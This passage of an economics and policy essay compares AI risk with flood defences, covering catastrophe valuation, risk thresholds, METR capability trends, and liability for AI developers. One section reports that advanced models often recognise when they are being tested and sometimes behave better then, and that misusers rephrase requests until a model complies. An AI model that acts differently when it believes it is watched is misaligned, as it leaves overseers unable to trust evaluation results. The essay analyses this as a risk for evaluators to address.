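When an economic loss would hit everyone at once, there is reason to pay more than the expected loss to prevent it. Protection against a loss that can be spread thinly over many people is worth about as much as the expected loss, but a loss that hits everyone can't be spread this way, and losing income hurts more as people get poorer. Under a common assumption about how the benefit of income falls as people get richer, society would give up about 1 per cent of its income to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing half of it, which is twice the expected loss. To remove a 1 per cent chance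 of losing nine-tenths, it would give up 8.3 per cent, about nine times the expected loss.

Somebody with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying faces that risk whether or not the neighbours would die too, and no insurance pool can bring anyone back. But workers who accept a risky job for extra pay usually expect their families to survive them and perhaps collect life insurance. The wages that economists use to calculate the value of a statistical life therefore don't measure what people would pay to prevent a disaster that also kills their children, and the usual value is probably too low for such a disaster.

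### Prices from small risks

A more familiar objection is that the value placed on a life becomes absurd when multiplied by the world's population. At 10 million dollars each, 8 billion lives come to 80 quadrillion dollars, roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that sum, so it can't be what anyone is willing to pay.

The trouble comes from using a price for small changes in risk to value a very large one. Consider a person with 2 million dollars to spend over the rest of her life. Suppose that money is worth nothing to her after death, and that the benefit of being alive with wealth w is the fifth root of w, which makes her value of a statistical life 10 million dollars when her risk is small. The most she would pay to remove a risk of death p is

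w × [1 − (1 − p)⁵]

| Risk removed | 10 million dollars × risk | The most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $819,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.94 million |
| Certain death | $10 million | $2 million |

Multiplying a risk by the value of a statistical life is nearly right for risks up to 1 per cent but badly wrong for a risk of one half. The error depends on how much each person's own risk changes, not on how many other people are in danger. Shulman and Thornley can safely multiply because their package changes each American's risk only slightly. Even for a plan to save humanity from certain extinction, people could pay at most everything they have.

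The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found a second reason for care in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Several catastrophes may threaten a society at once, and it has only one income with which to prevent them. In their model, w is the share of its consumption that society would give up, now and for ever, to rule out one kind of catastrophe. If aversion to losses takes the same form as in the income example above, the shares for two kinds of catastrophe combine like this:

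w₁₂/(1 − w₁₂) = w₁/(1 − w₁) + w₂/(1 − w₂)

If society would give up half of its consumption to rule out either catastrophe alone, both terms on the right are 1. Then w₁₂, the share it would give up to rule out both, is two-thirds, whereas adding the two separate shares would give 100 per cent.

Suppose protection against each danger costs 40 per cent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because society would give up 50 per cent for it. But once society has bought the first, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption for the second, which costs 40 per cent of what remains. It should therefore buy only one. An analyst who examined the two projects separately would wrongly recommend both.

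The effect is tiny when the sums are small. If each protection alone were worth 1 per cent of consumption, the two together would be worth 1.98 per cent. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about 0.1 per cent of American output a year, so it can cover pandemics, nuclear war and AI without serious competition between them. A government would have to consider all the catastrophes it faces together if it spent something like 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI alone, the optimal amount in Jones's model.

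In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021), Martin and Pindyck added deaths to the model by converting a given loss of life into the drop in consumption that would be equally bad. Using ordinary values of a statistical life, they found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth at least 10 per cent of annual consumption. So even a careful treatment of large losses can justify far more spending than governments now undertake.

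### Local criteria for the whole world

Limits on probability are harder to scale up than prices. The Bureau of Reclamation's threshold for expected loss is 0.001 lives a year, so it allows a failure that kills N people a yearly probability of at most 0.001/N. Dutch planners have used a stricter guide value of 0.001/N² for industrial sites that handle dangerous substances, under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

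| Deaths | Reclamation's line (0.001/N) | Dutch guide value (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 per year | 1 in 1 billion per year |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in 10 trillion per year | 1.6 in 10²³ per year |

The last row comes from dividing 0.001 by 8 billion for Reclamation's line and by the square of 8 billion for the Dutch rule. Reclamation's line would allow human extinction about once in 8 trillion years, nearly 600 times the age of the universe. The Dutch rule is stricter by a factor of N, the number of deaths. For an accident with ten deaths that is a factor of ten, a difference two reasonable agencies might well have, but for extinction it is a factor of 8 billion.

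Neither figure could serve as a limit. Asteroids large enough to threaten humanity strike perhaps once in 100 million years, so the natural risk is already some 80,000 times what Reclamation's line would allow. No test or calculation could show that a technology's risk was that low. A regulator who took the figure literally would have to forbid any activity with a conceivable path to extinction, including some research on viruses. The threshold also implies a strange price. At 10 million dollars per life, removing a risk to all of humanity that was barely tolerable under the threshold would be worth no more than 10,000 dollars a year.

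The agencies never meant their rules to cover a global catastrophe. Reclamation's line stops falling at 1,000 deaths, and its threshold applies to each dam separately, not to all its dams and dikes combined. Going from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 8 million, compared with about 85 for the Dutch surge estimates. Nobody has observed how risk tolerance changes for disasters larger than those the agencies had in mind.

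A limit on each person's risk scales up more sensibly, because it doesn't depend on how many others are in danger. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per year would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, worth 80 billion dollars at the American value of a life, so further cheap safety measures would easily pass a cost-benefit test. One could argue for a stricter limit on extinction risk because extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations. The criteria for dams and chemical plants don't support that argument, because the engineers who wrote them had no reason to consider either loss.

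## A hazard that changes while the defence is being built

A yearly limit on each person's risk, like the Dutch limit for floods, suits a danger that stays much the same from year to year. Flood engineers have usually assumed that floods do, treating each year's highest water level as a draw from the same probability distribution. This assumption, which hydrologists call stationarity, lets engineers use the past hundred years of tide readings to design a dike for the next hundred.

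The assumption that a hazard stays the same while the defence is being built fails for AI, because the systems that developers will sell in three years don't exist yet. It also fails for floods, so the comparison depends on how fast each hazard changes and in what way. A hazard can drift, growing over the years; it can be a transition that people go through once; or it can respond to the defence, as a burglar tries the windows after finding the front door locked.

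### How fast floods change

In *Science*, Milly and six co-authors (2008) declared the death of stationarity, the assumption that rivers will keep behaving as they have in the past. Most of the more than 500 billion dollars the world was spending each year on water infrastructure relied on that assumption. Global warming was undermining it as warmer air carried more moisture, seas rose and glaciers shrank. Planners had sensible reasons for waiting to respond. River flows hadn't clearly left their historical range, few people trusted climate projections, and the safety margins added to allow for short records also covered small changes in climate. But by 2008 climate models could reproduce observed changes in river flow, and the conditions a new dam was designed for would probably change within its lifetime. Milly and his co-authors acknowledged that attempts to detect a worldwide change in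 flood frequency had given mixed results.

In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) agreed that the climate is changing but not that engineers should give up the old statistics. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, answered them and other critics with a simple model:

Z = a + bz

Here Z is the flood in a given year and z is a random part whose distribution never changes. The terms a and b shift and stretch that distribution over time. If the sea rises by a known amount each year, an engineer can subtract the rise from the tide record, analyse what remains in the usual way, and add the future rise at the end. The critics had already objected that a changing distribution gives engineers more to estimate and so makes the result less certain. Without credible predictions, they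 preferred to keep the old distribution and allow for more uncertainty. Milly and colleagues pointed out that anyone who allows more uncertainty for the future than for the past has already accepted that the distribution changes. They conceded that nobody had yet found a good successor to stationarity.

Neither remedy is available for AI, because forecasters have no long record to adjust.

Dutch law requires dike managers to reassess their dikes regularly. In a regulation, the Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2022) explains that a dike's flooding probability changes with the climate, the sinking of the land, the ageing of the dike and emergency measures in Germany. Managers must therefore recalculate it at least once every twelve years, and sooner if they observe changes that call for it. The minister must also revise the rules for the calculation within twelve years. Between assessments,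 managers monitor the water and the dike continuously and report every year, according to IPLO's *Kader zorgplicht primaire keringen* (2024). Until 2023, the full national assessment took place every six years, according to ENW's *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming*.

The first round of reviews under the new norms ended in 2022. In a letter to parliament on the *Deltaprogramma* (2023), the minister reported that 62 per cent of the 237 stretches did not yet meet their lower limit. This was largely expected, because the norms anticipate the population, economy and climate of 2050, and managers have until then to comply. But the estimated length of dike that needs work had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 2,000 kilometres since 2014, mostly because of better knowledge of how strong the dikes were. So even for a slow hazard, a review can change the estimated risk considerably when the sea level has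 hardly changed.

### Twelve years of AI progress

The sea's own drift during an assessment cycle is small. At Hoek van Holland, the sea reaches a level 81 centimetres higher only a tenth as often. If it rises by 4 millimetres a year, it gains about 5 centimetres in twelve years, and the yearly chance that it reaches the top of a dike grows by a factor of

10^(4.8/81) ≈ 1.15

That is an increase of 15 per cent. At a centimetre a year, the increase would be about 40 per cent.

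No comparable measure of danger exists for AI, but researchers do measure its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that the model is predicted to complete at a given rate, such as half the time. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurement in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

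| If task length doubles every | Doublings in twelve years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 40 | 1 trillion times |
| 131 days | 33.5 | 12 billion times |
| 196 days | 22 | 5 million times |
| 1 year | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 3 years | 4 | 16 times |

The growth in the first row would turn a working week into some 22 billion years of work, longer than the age of the universe. This calculation is not a forecast, since either the trend will slow down or the measure will become meaningless long before a Dutch assessment cycle is over. At the current rate, task length takes about three weeks to grow by 15 per cent, the slower of the two increases for the dike.

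Some people think the measure is already a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 to 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates imply.

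METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These findings are a good reason not to treat the trend as a forecast of what AI will do in offices and laboratories. They are less reassuring about misuse, because some dangerous tasks are easy to check. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can let a model try again. Even if useful ability doubled only every three years, it would grow sixteenfold in twelve years, while the chance that the sea overtops a dike would rise by 15 to 40 per cent over the same period. Reviewing AI safeguards once every twelve years would be too slow, because the systems they were designed for would no longer be in use.

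Reviewing them more often helps only if the measurements are good enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper figure is 13 times the lower one, a difference of more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR has since added harder tasks. The pace can change as well: Anthropic's scores on its own index of ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

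### A danger that comes once

A yearly rate can also mislead when the danger doesn't last. A 1 per cent chance of disaster, spread over a decade, averages about 1 in 1,000 per year. That is ten times the old Dutch figure of 1 in 10,000. But the sea comes back every winter, while the danger from the arrival of very capable AI may never recur once people have got through it. The comparison therefore depends on how long a period we consider:

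| Period | One-time risk of 1%, all in the first decade | 1 in 10,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80 years | 1% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 63% |

A person with ten years left faces ten times as much risk from the one-time danger as from the yearly one. For a newborn, the two risks are nearly equal. If both disasters would end humanity, someone who cares about the next thousand years should much prefer the one-time risk. Discounting future harm, as economists do, gives a result in between. At 3 per cent a year, the one-time risk is about two and a half times as bad as the yearly one, even if the yearly one goes on for ever.

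A regulator who spreads a one-time risk evenly over ten years and applies the yearly limit for dikes will usually be too strict, at least if the limit is meant to protect people over a lifetime. Limiting the total risk of the transition would be better. The Dutch ceiling on a person's risk of dying in a flood, 1 in 100,000 per year, adds up to about 0.08 per cent over 80 years. A developer could apply that total to the whole transition, which would allow eight times as much risk over the decade as the yearly ceiling does. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would still be more than twelve times that limit.

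The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as people remain exposed, from step risks, which come with a single event. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses this distinction to ask whether people should delay superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. He guesses that each year of delay would lower the AI risk by about 1 percentage point, because researchers would have more time to learn how to control such systems. He gets this figure by assuming that the risk would be 50 per cent if superintelligence arrived at once and that solving the problem would take about 50 years. During a delay people would remain exposed to other risks, but asteroids and volcanoes add only 0.0001 points a year, and engineered pandemics would add about 0.03 points a year on Ord's estimate of 3 per cent per century.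 On these figures a delay lowers the total risk, even if safety research reduces the AI risk by only a tenth as much as McAleese assumes.

McAleese's argument also requires the danger to end, and he assumes that a superintelligent system with the right goals would prevent later catastrophes. If it didn't, developers would keep releasing new systems, and each release could bring a new danger. With a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster per generation of models and two generations a year, the risk would be about 0.2 per cent every year, indefinitely. The comparison with dikes would then work again, because the risk would be a yearly hazard like any other.

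A temporary danger can justify much higher annual spending than a permanent one. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, spending 10 billion dollars a year for ever costs as much as spending 39 billion a year for ten years. A government willing to pay the first amount against a permanent hazard could pay the second against an equally serious hazard that lasts a decade, and then stop. If the danger lasts for 20 years, though, the same money allows only about 22 billion a year, and a government that has planned for ten will run out halfway. Since nobody knows when the AI transition will begin or end, committing the whole sum to a fixed period would be risky.

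### When the hazard reacts to the defence

Raising a dike does not make storms hit the coast any differently, but terrorists may respond to a new defence by choosing another target. In the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk assessment to rank possible biological attacks, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices. In 2008 a National Academies committee criticised the method, partly because the terrorists in the model did not adapt to the defenders' actions.

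In a simple example, terrorists attempt one attack a year, on either the power grid or the water supply, and both attacks would do equal harm. An attack on the grid succeeds 10 per cent of the time and one on the water supply 4 per cent, so they attack the grid. The government then pays for protection that lowers their chance against the grid to 1 per cent. They switch to the water supply, so the yearly risk of a successful attack falls from 10 to 4 per cent, and not to the 1 per cent expected by an analyst who assumes they will keep attacking the grid. Once their chance against the grid is down to 4 per cent, further protection there is wasted, because it only changes where they attack.

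Barry Ezell and other risk analysts defended probabilistic methods in 2010 as one tool among several, which analysts could combine with models of how attackers make decisions. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox replied a year later that even excellent experts can mislead a defender, because attackers act on information the experts lack. For example, experts may correctly say that a certain kind of plan works one time in ten. But if terrorists can find out beforehand whether their plan will work, and go ahead only if it will, nearly all the attacks that take place will succeed.

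Both points apply to people who misuse AI. They can rephrase a request until a model complies, switch to another company's model, or easily test a plan many times. A developer's estimate of how often a safeguard stops an ordinary user may be a poor guide to how often it stops someone who has spent a week looking for a way around it.

An AI model may also respond to the defence itself. Since 2025 developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced models often recognise when they are taking a test, sometimes remarking on it in their written reasoning, and that some behave better when they do. No dike holds more firmly because an inspector is standing on it. If a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises, and recognises a share r of them, then

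failure rate in tests = (1 − r) × failure rate in use

Suppose an AI model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests and recognises half of them, its failure rate in use is 2 per cent. If it recognises nine out of ten, the rate is 10 per cent. A more capable model may be better at telling a test from real work, so its test results could improve while its behaviour in use stayed the same.

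This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. It could even behave worse, for instance by attacking a real company's computers because it thinks they are part of an exercise. An evaluator has to find out whether recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, and how. That requires more realistic tests and ways of examining a model's internal workings directly, an expense dam engineers don't have. Against this kind of hazard, money spent on these methods is worth more than money spent on repeating the old tests.

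### Protection that attracts people

Flood defences also encourage people to build on land that floods. The American geographer Gilbert White described this pattern, now known as the levee effect, in the 1940s. After a hurricane flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government paid for stronger levees, and developers built thousands of houses on low ground behind them. Hurricane Katrina flooded many of those houses in 2005.

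If a dike lowers the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and ten times as many people then move in behind it, the expected number of deaths per year stays the same, but floods are rarer and each one kills more people. Something like this has happened in the Netherlands. About 9 million people now live on land that could flood, and that land produces some 70 per cent of the country's GDP. The Dutch Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management gives the growth of towns and businesses as one reason for the stricter norms along the rivers.

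Because of the levee effect, a planner who counts only the people living behind a dike today will get the future death toll wrong. The dike may still be worth building, because the good land and shorter journeys that people gain by moving behind it can outweigh the expected loss.

Safety research could encourage riskier uses of AI in the same way. If a company made its agents ten times less likely to fail at each task but then gave them twenty times as many tasks, it would see twice as many failures. It might also trust them with tasks where a failure does more damage. Some evidence suggests that companies hand over more work as models improve. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Those are informal self-ratings,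 and most of the improvement probably came from greater ability rather than safety work, so they don't measure how strongly developers respond to better safeguards.

Experience with cars suggests that riskier behaviour needn't cancel the benefit of protection. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had reacted to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, so the equipment saved hardly any lives overall. Most later researchers found a much smaller reaction, and seat belts do save lives. A government that pays for AI safety should still estimate how much more widely companies will use their systems as a result, and subtract the added risk from the benefit. Just as towns can forbid building on the lowest land behind a dike, a regulator could forbid the most dangerous uses of AI until the new safeguards have been shown to work.

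### Paying for safeguards that go out of date

A 1-billion-dollar dike that lasts a century costs about 32 million dollars a year at 3 per cent interest. An AI safeguard with the same price that is useless after two years costs about 523 million a year. The safeguard has to do more than 16 times as much good each year to be equally worth buying. A sum that is reasonable for a dike may therefore be far too high for a filter that works only on this year's models.

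A safety margin also runs out sooner for AI than for floods. If the sea rises by a centimetre a year, half a metre of spare height on a sea wall lasts 50 years. If a safeguard can cope with models that complete tasks ten times as long as today's models can, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the margin lasts one year.

Flood defences can also go out of date. The Dutch spent years widening their river channels to lower high water because their engineers thought the main problem was that the dikes were too low. Newer research has shown that many of the same dikes are also too weak. Replacing an AI safeguard is usually far quicker than rebuilding a dike. A developer can send a better filter to every user of its own service in a day, while the Dutch expect to be strengthening dikes until 2050, at an average of 12 million euros per kilometre. Discovering that an AI safeguard has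 failed and inventing a better one take more time, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

For these reasons, governments should favour spending that keeps its value when AI models change. Hospitals, vaccine stocks and trained inspectors will be useful whatever systems companies build next, and so will a duty to report incidents.

Rules go out of date as well. If a fixed rule brought benefits worth 10 billion dollars in its first year and the benefits halved every year after that, it would bring about 20 billion over ten years. If reviews costing 2 billion a year kept the benefits at 10 billion a year, the net total would be 80 billion. But if the fixed rule's benefits fell by only 1 per cent a year, as they might for a dike, it would bring nearly 96 billion without reviews. Reviews would then cost more than they gained.

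This sum leaves out a danger of frequent revision: companies can press for weaker limits at every review, and a government can change a limit it finds inconvenient. The Dutch reduce this danger by separating the norm from the method of checking it. Parliament wrote the highest permitted flooding probabilities into law in 2017, and they have stayed the same through the first round of assessments, while the minister keeps updating the calculations. A law on AI could similarly fix how much risk the public should bear and let a regulator replace the tests every few months. The organisers of the 2025 meeting on risk thresholds in Paris report that participants wanted regular reassessment of the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own, but for a hazard that changes this fast, revising the tests is more urgent.

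A regulator could also bring a review forward when certain events occur, as Dutch law does. Anthropic has set itself a trigger of this sort. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity in its own AI development by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said that it did not believe it had reached that point. METR's best guess for October was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

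Those figures are too uncertain and too close to the line for an outsider to say whether Anthropic has crossed it. The public can't check them either. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. The Dutch inspectorate, by comparison, sent parliament a report on the results for all 237 stretches of dike.

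## A hazard made by companies: who should pay, and the option of not building it

Anthropic could withhold its evidence because it is a private company with rivals. Public authorities maintain the Dutch dikes, and nobody owns the sea. Many writers on AI risk point out that companies create this hazard, but they draw different conclusions. Some expect people to pay more to remove a danger that others impose on them. Others think taxpayers should pay nothing because the companies should cover the cost. Still others ask why anyone should pay for protection against a system that its developer could choose not to build.

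### Whether the cause changes what people will pay

Economists usually assume that the value of preventing a harm depends on the harm and not on its cause. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested this on 1,441 volunteers visiting a science museum in San Francisco. The volunteers read one-line headlines about threats to health or the environment, each with a possible remedy. About half said how much they would voluntarily contribute to each remedy on their tax return. For three of the problems, some volunteers read that the cause was natural and others that people were responsible.

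| Problem | Average offer, natural cause | Average offer, human cause |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer among farm workers | $11.40 | $12.97 |
| Threat to dolphins | $6.35 | $18.85 |
| Threat to Australian mammals | $8.35 | $8.49 |

Averaged over the three problems, the volunteers offered about 50 per cent more when humans were the cause. Nearly all of that increase came from the dolphin problem, and without that problem the increase was 9 per cent. The volunteers were mostly Californians, and none of them had to pay what they offered. An earlier study by the same psychologists and two colleagues, *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), covered 16 issues and also found that a human cause had a significant effect, which "was not large".

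Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP*, ran a field experiment in the Netherlands and found that people would pay significantly more to correct a problem if humans had caused it. They attributed this to outrage, and found no support for the idea that moral responsibility matters. But *The Role of Cultural Worldviews in Willingness to Pay for Environmental Policy*, a survey of divers in Florida, cites a 1999 experiment in which people offered less for a public good when humans had caused the need for it.

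These offers are also hard to read as prices. Kahneman and Ritov's volunteers offered an average of $18 to $23 to clean up toxic waste dumps, whether the plan covered 4 dumps or 20. They offered $17.35 to deal with a rise in myeloma, a cancer, among the young, but only $12.80 for a rise in myeloma in general, which would include the young. Kahneman and Ritov concluded that such answers express how strongly people feel about a problem, on a dollar scale. A government can't divide such an answer by the size of a risk to get a price per life.

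Comparisons between causes of death are more useful. The economist Kip Viscusi asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between measures that prevented different kinds of death. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. Viscusi's explanations include the dread of terrorism and a feeling that people who live in the path of hurricanes are partly responsible for their danger. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, similarly thought that dread and lack of control might double the value of a statistical life for terrorism.

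But Viscusi's respondents valued preventing traffic deaths about as highly as preventing terrorism deaths, even though traffic deaths are rarely intentional. His results may therefore show a discount for natural disasters as much as a premium for malice. If an AI catastrophe is more like a traffic accident or an attack than a hurricane, a price taken from flood protection could be too low by a factor of about two. A price based on wages, like the one Shulman and Thornley use, already comes from human-made dangers at work. In either case, a factor of two is small compared with the disagreement over the probabilities, where estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

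### Starr's thousandfold difference

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, on whom Khlaaf and West draw, compared the death rates of various activities with rough estimates of what each was worth to the people exposed. He suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. If he was right, the argument that willingness to pay carries over to AI has a serious gap, because wages for dangerous jobs show only what risks people accept by choice.

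Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*. Starr had drawn two parallel lines, with the accepted risk rising as the cube of the benefit on both. Otway and Cohen found that the risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. These curves cross, so there is no constant gap between them.

The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Many people would say they travel by motor vehicle and plane voluntarily. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. With so few points, moving one changes the whole curve.

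A more basic problem is that accident statistics record the risks people have put up with, which may differ from those they would have agreed to if they had known the odds and had an alternative. Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and control seem to matter, which is a reason to be stricter about AI than about rock climbing. But nobody has good evidence for a factor of 1,000, and Starr attached careful warnings to his own figures.

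### The owner of the danger

One result from the San Francisco museum suggests that people can care about a problem and still refuse to pay to address it. The volunteers rated toxic spills the most important of 37 issues, but only 43 per cent of those asked would give anything towards dealing with them, which put the issue 30th. Kahneman and Ritov suspected that many refused because they thought somebody else was responsible, though the study couldn't confirm it. A survey that asked taxpayers to contribute to AI safety might get the same response, and an economist who took the refusals at face value would conclude that people don't care about the danger.

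Reactors and many dams are closer precedents for AI than dikes are, because the hazard comes from something people build and run, usually for profit. No one is responsible for a storm, so the people behind a dike pay for it, but a reservoir's owner can be held liable for the damage it causes. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke into disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought the water there for his own purposes.

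Charging the owner also has an economic advantage, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes will compare the price of each safeguard with the damage it prevents. The company will pass some of the cost on to customers, so people who use a dangerous product will pay more of its true cost than people who don't.

British law makes the owner pay for prevention as well as for damage. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered whether an employer should have shored up the side of an underground road that collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. It held that an employer may refuse a precaution only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Parliament extended the duty to protecting the public in 1974. A prosecuted company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and lack of money is no excuse.

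No statute defines gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the British safety regulator suggested that a company should spend up to about twice the value of the benefit when the risk to the public is low, and up to about ten times when it is high. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year. It prevents 0.09 expected deaths a year, which is worth £180,000 a year at £2 million per life, roughly the British figure. A safeguard that cost £1 million a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with a factor of ten the company would have to install it, because the limit would be £1.8 million a year.

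On this precedent, the fact that a company created a hazard can increase how much is worth spending on protection, as well as change who pays. A critic can object that the extra £820,000 would save more lives in a hospital. The usual defence is that risk estimates are uncertain and the company has an interest in understating the risk, so the factor works as a safety margin. That defence seems stronger for AI than for a coal mine. Applying the rule still requires an estimate of what a safeguard achieves. British inspectors often avoid that calculation by asking whether the company has followed established good practice, but AI developers have little established practice to follow.

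### Why liability runs out

In 1957 American power companies would not build reactors because they could not buy enough insurance. An Atomic Energy Commission study that year estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do 7 billion dollars of damage to property. Private insurers offered 60 million dollars of cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another 500 million from the government and capped total liability for an accident at the combined 560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case.

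The system now relies on the industry's money. Each site carries 500 million dollars of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to about 166 million dollars per reactor, in yearly instalments, which brings the total to about 16 billion. Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage above that, so compensation for the rest would depend on a political decision. At 10 million dollars per life, 16 billion would cover 1,600 deaths, with nothing left for property damage.

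Price-Anderson is often called a subsidy, because without its cap on liability an operator would need more insurance. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at only about 600,000 dollars per reactor per year, though such estimates depend on the probability of a severe accident, which can't be determined from the operating record. The Act also helps victims, because after a serious accident the companies give up most of their legal defences and people don't have to prove that anybody was careless.

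Removing the cap would not solve the problem. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the Fukushima accident has cost more than 20 trillion yen, far more than TEPCO could pay. The state took control of the company in 2012 and lent it the money for compensation. A company can lose no more than it owns, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. If a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, the disaster does damage D and the company has assets A, then

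value of the safeguard to society = Δp × D

value of the safeguard to the company = Δp × A, if A is smaller than D

Suppose an AI company is worth 500 billion dollars and a disaster would kill a million people, a loss of 10 trillion dollars. A safeguard that cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth 10 billion dollars to society but only 500 million to the company, which can't lose more than it is worth. If the safeguard costs 2 billion, a company that considers only its liability won't buy it. Liability couldn't be enforced at all after a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, because there would be no court and nobody to sue.

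Compulsory insurance helps up to a point, because an insurer that might have to pay will inspect the company and charge more if it is careless. But the whole American property insurance industry has capital of roughly 1 trillion dollars, a tenth of the loss in the example. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead award punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on the risk that they could have been far worse. If an AI system did 50 million dollars of damage and the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the 10-trillion-dollar disaster, the court would add punitive damages of 1 billion dollars, which the company can pay. Developers would then have a reason to prevent disasters that would never reach a court. But the court would need to know the chance of escalation, which nobody could measure for the break-ins of 2026.

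### Whether public money subsidises the developers

Since liability can't make companies pay for enough safety, a government might fund it. But developers already do some safety work to make their products sell, so public money may replace theirs. Suppose a company would have spent $1 billion a year on making its agents follow instructions. If the government funds $1 billion of similar research and the company cuts its own budget by $600 million, the public money adds only $400 million of research. The other $600 million goes to the shareholders, and the company can build its next model sooner.

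This objection is strong for research that improves one company's product, but weaker for work that companies have little reason to do, such as looking for flaws that would delay everybody's releases, or testing whether one company's safeguards would stop another company's model from misbehaving. A method that any developer may copy is also a poor investment for the developer that pays to invent it. A government that relied on companies for all its knowledge could not check their claims, so it needs its own testers even if the companies spend generously.

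Governments can make companies, rather than taxpayers, pay for such work. American law requires the NRC, whose inspectors are government employees, to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. A 1 per cent levy on AI sales of $100 billion a year would raise $1 billion a year, as much as the entire AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package. The public shouldn't have to pay for protection just because people value it, just as people who value clean water shouldn't have to pay a factory to stop polluting the river.

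One argument for public money holds even with a levy on AI developers, because vaccines and secure hospital computers also protect people against diseases and criminals that have nothing to do with those companies. It would be odd to charge the companies the whole cost, but it seems fair to charge them part of it if their products are the reason a hospital needs better defences.

### The rules at the end of 2026

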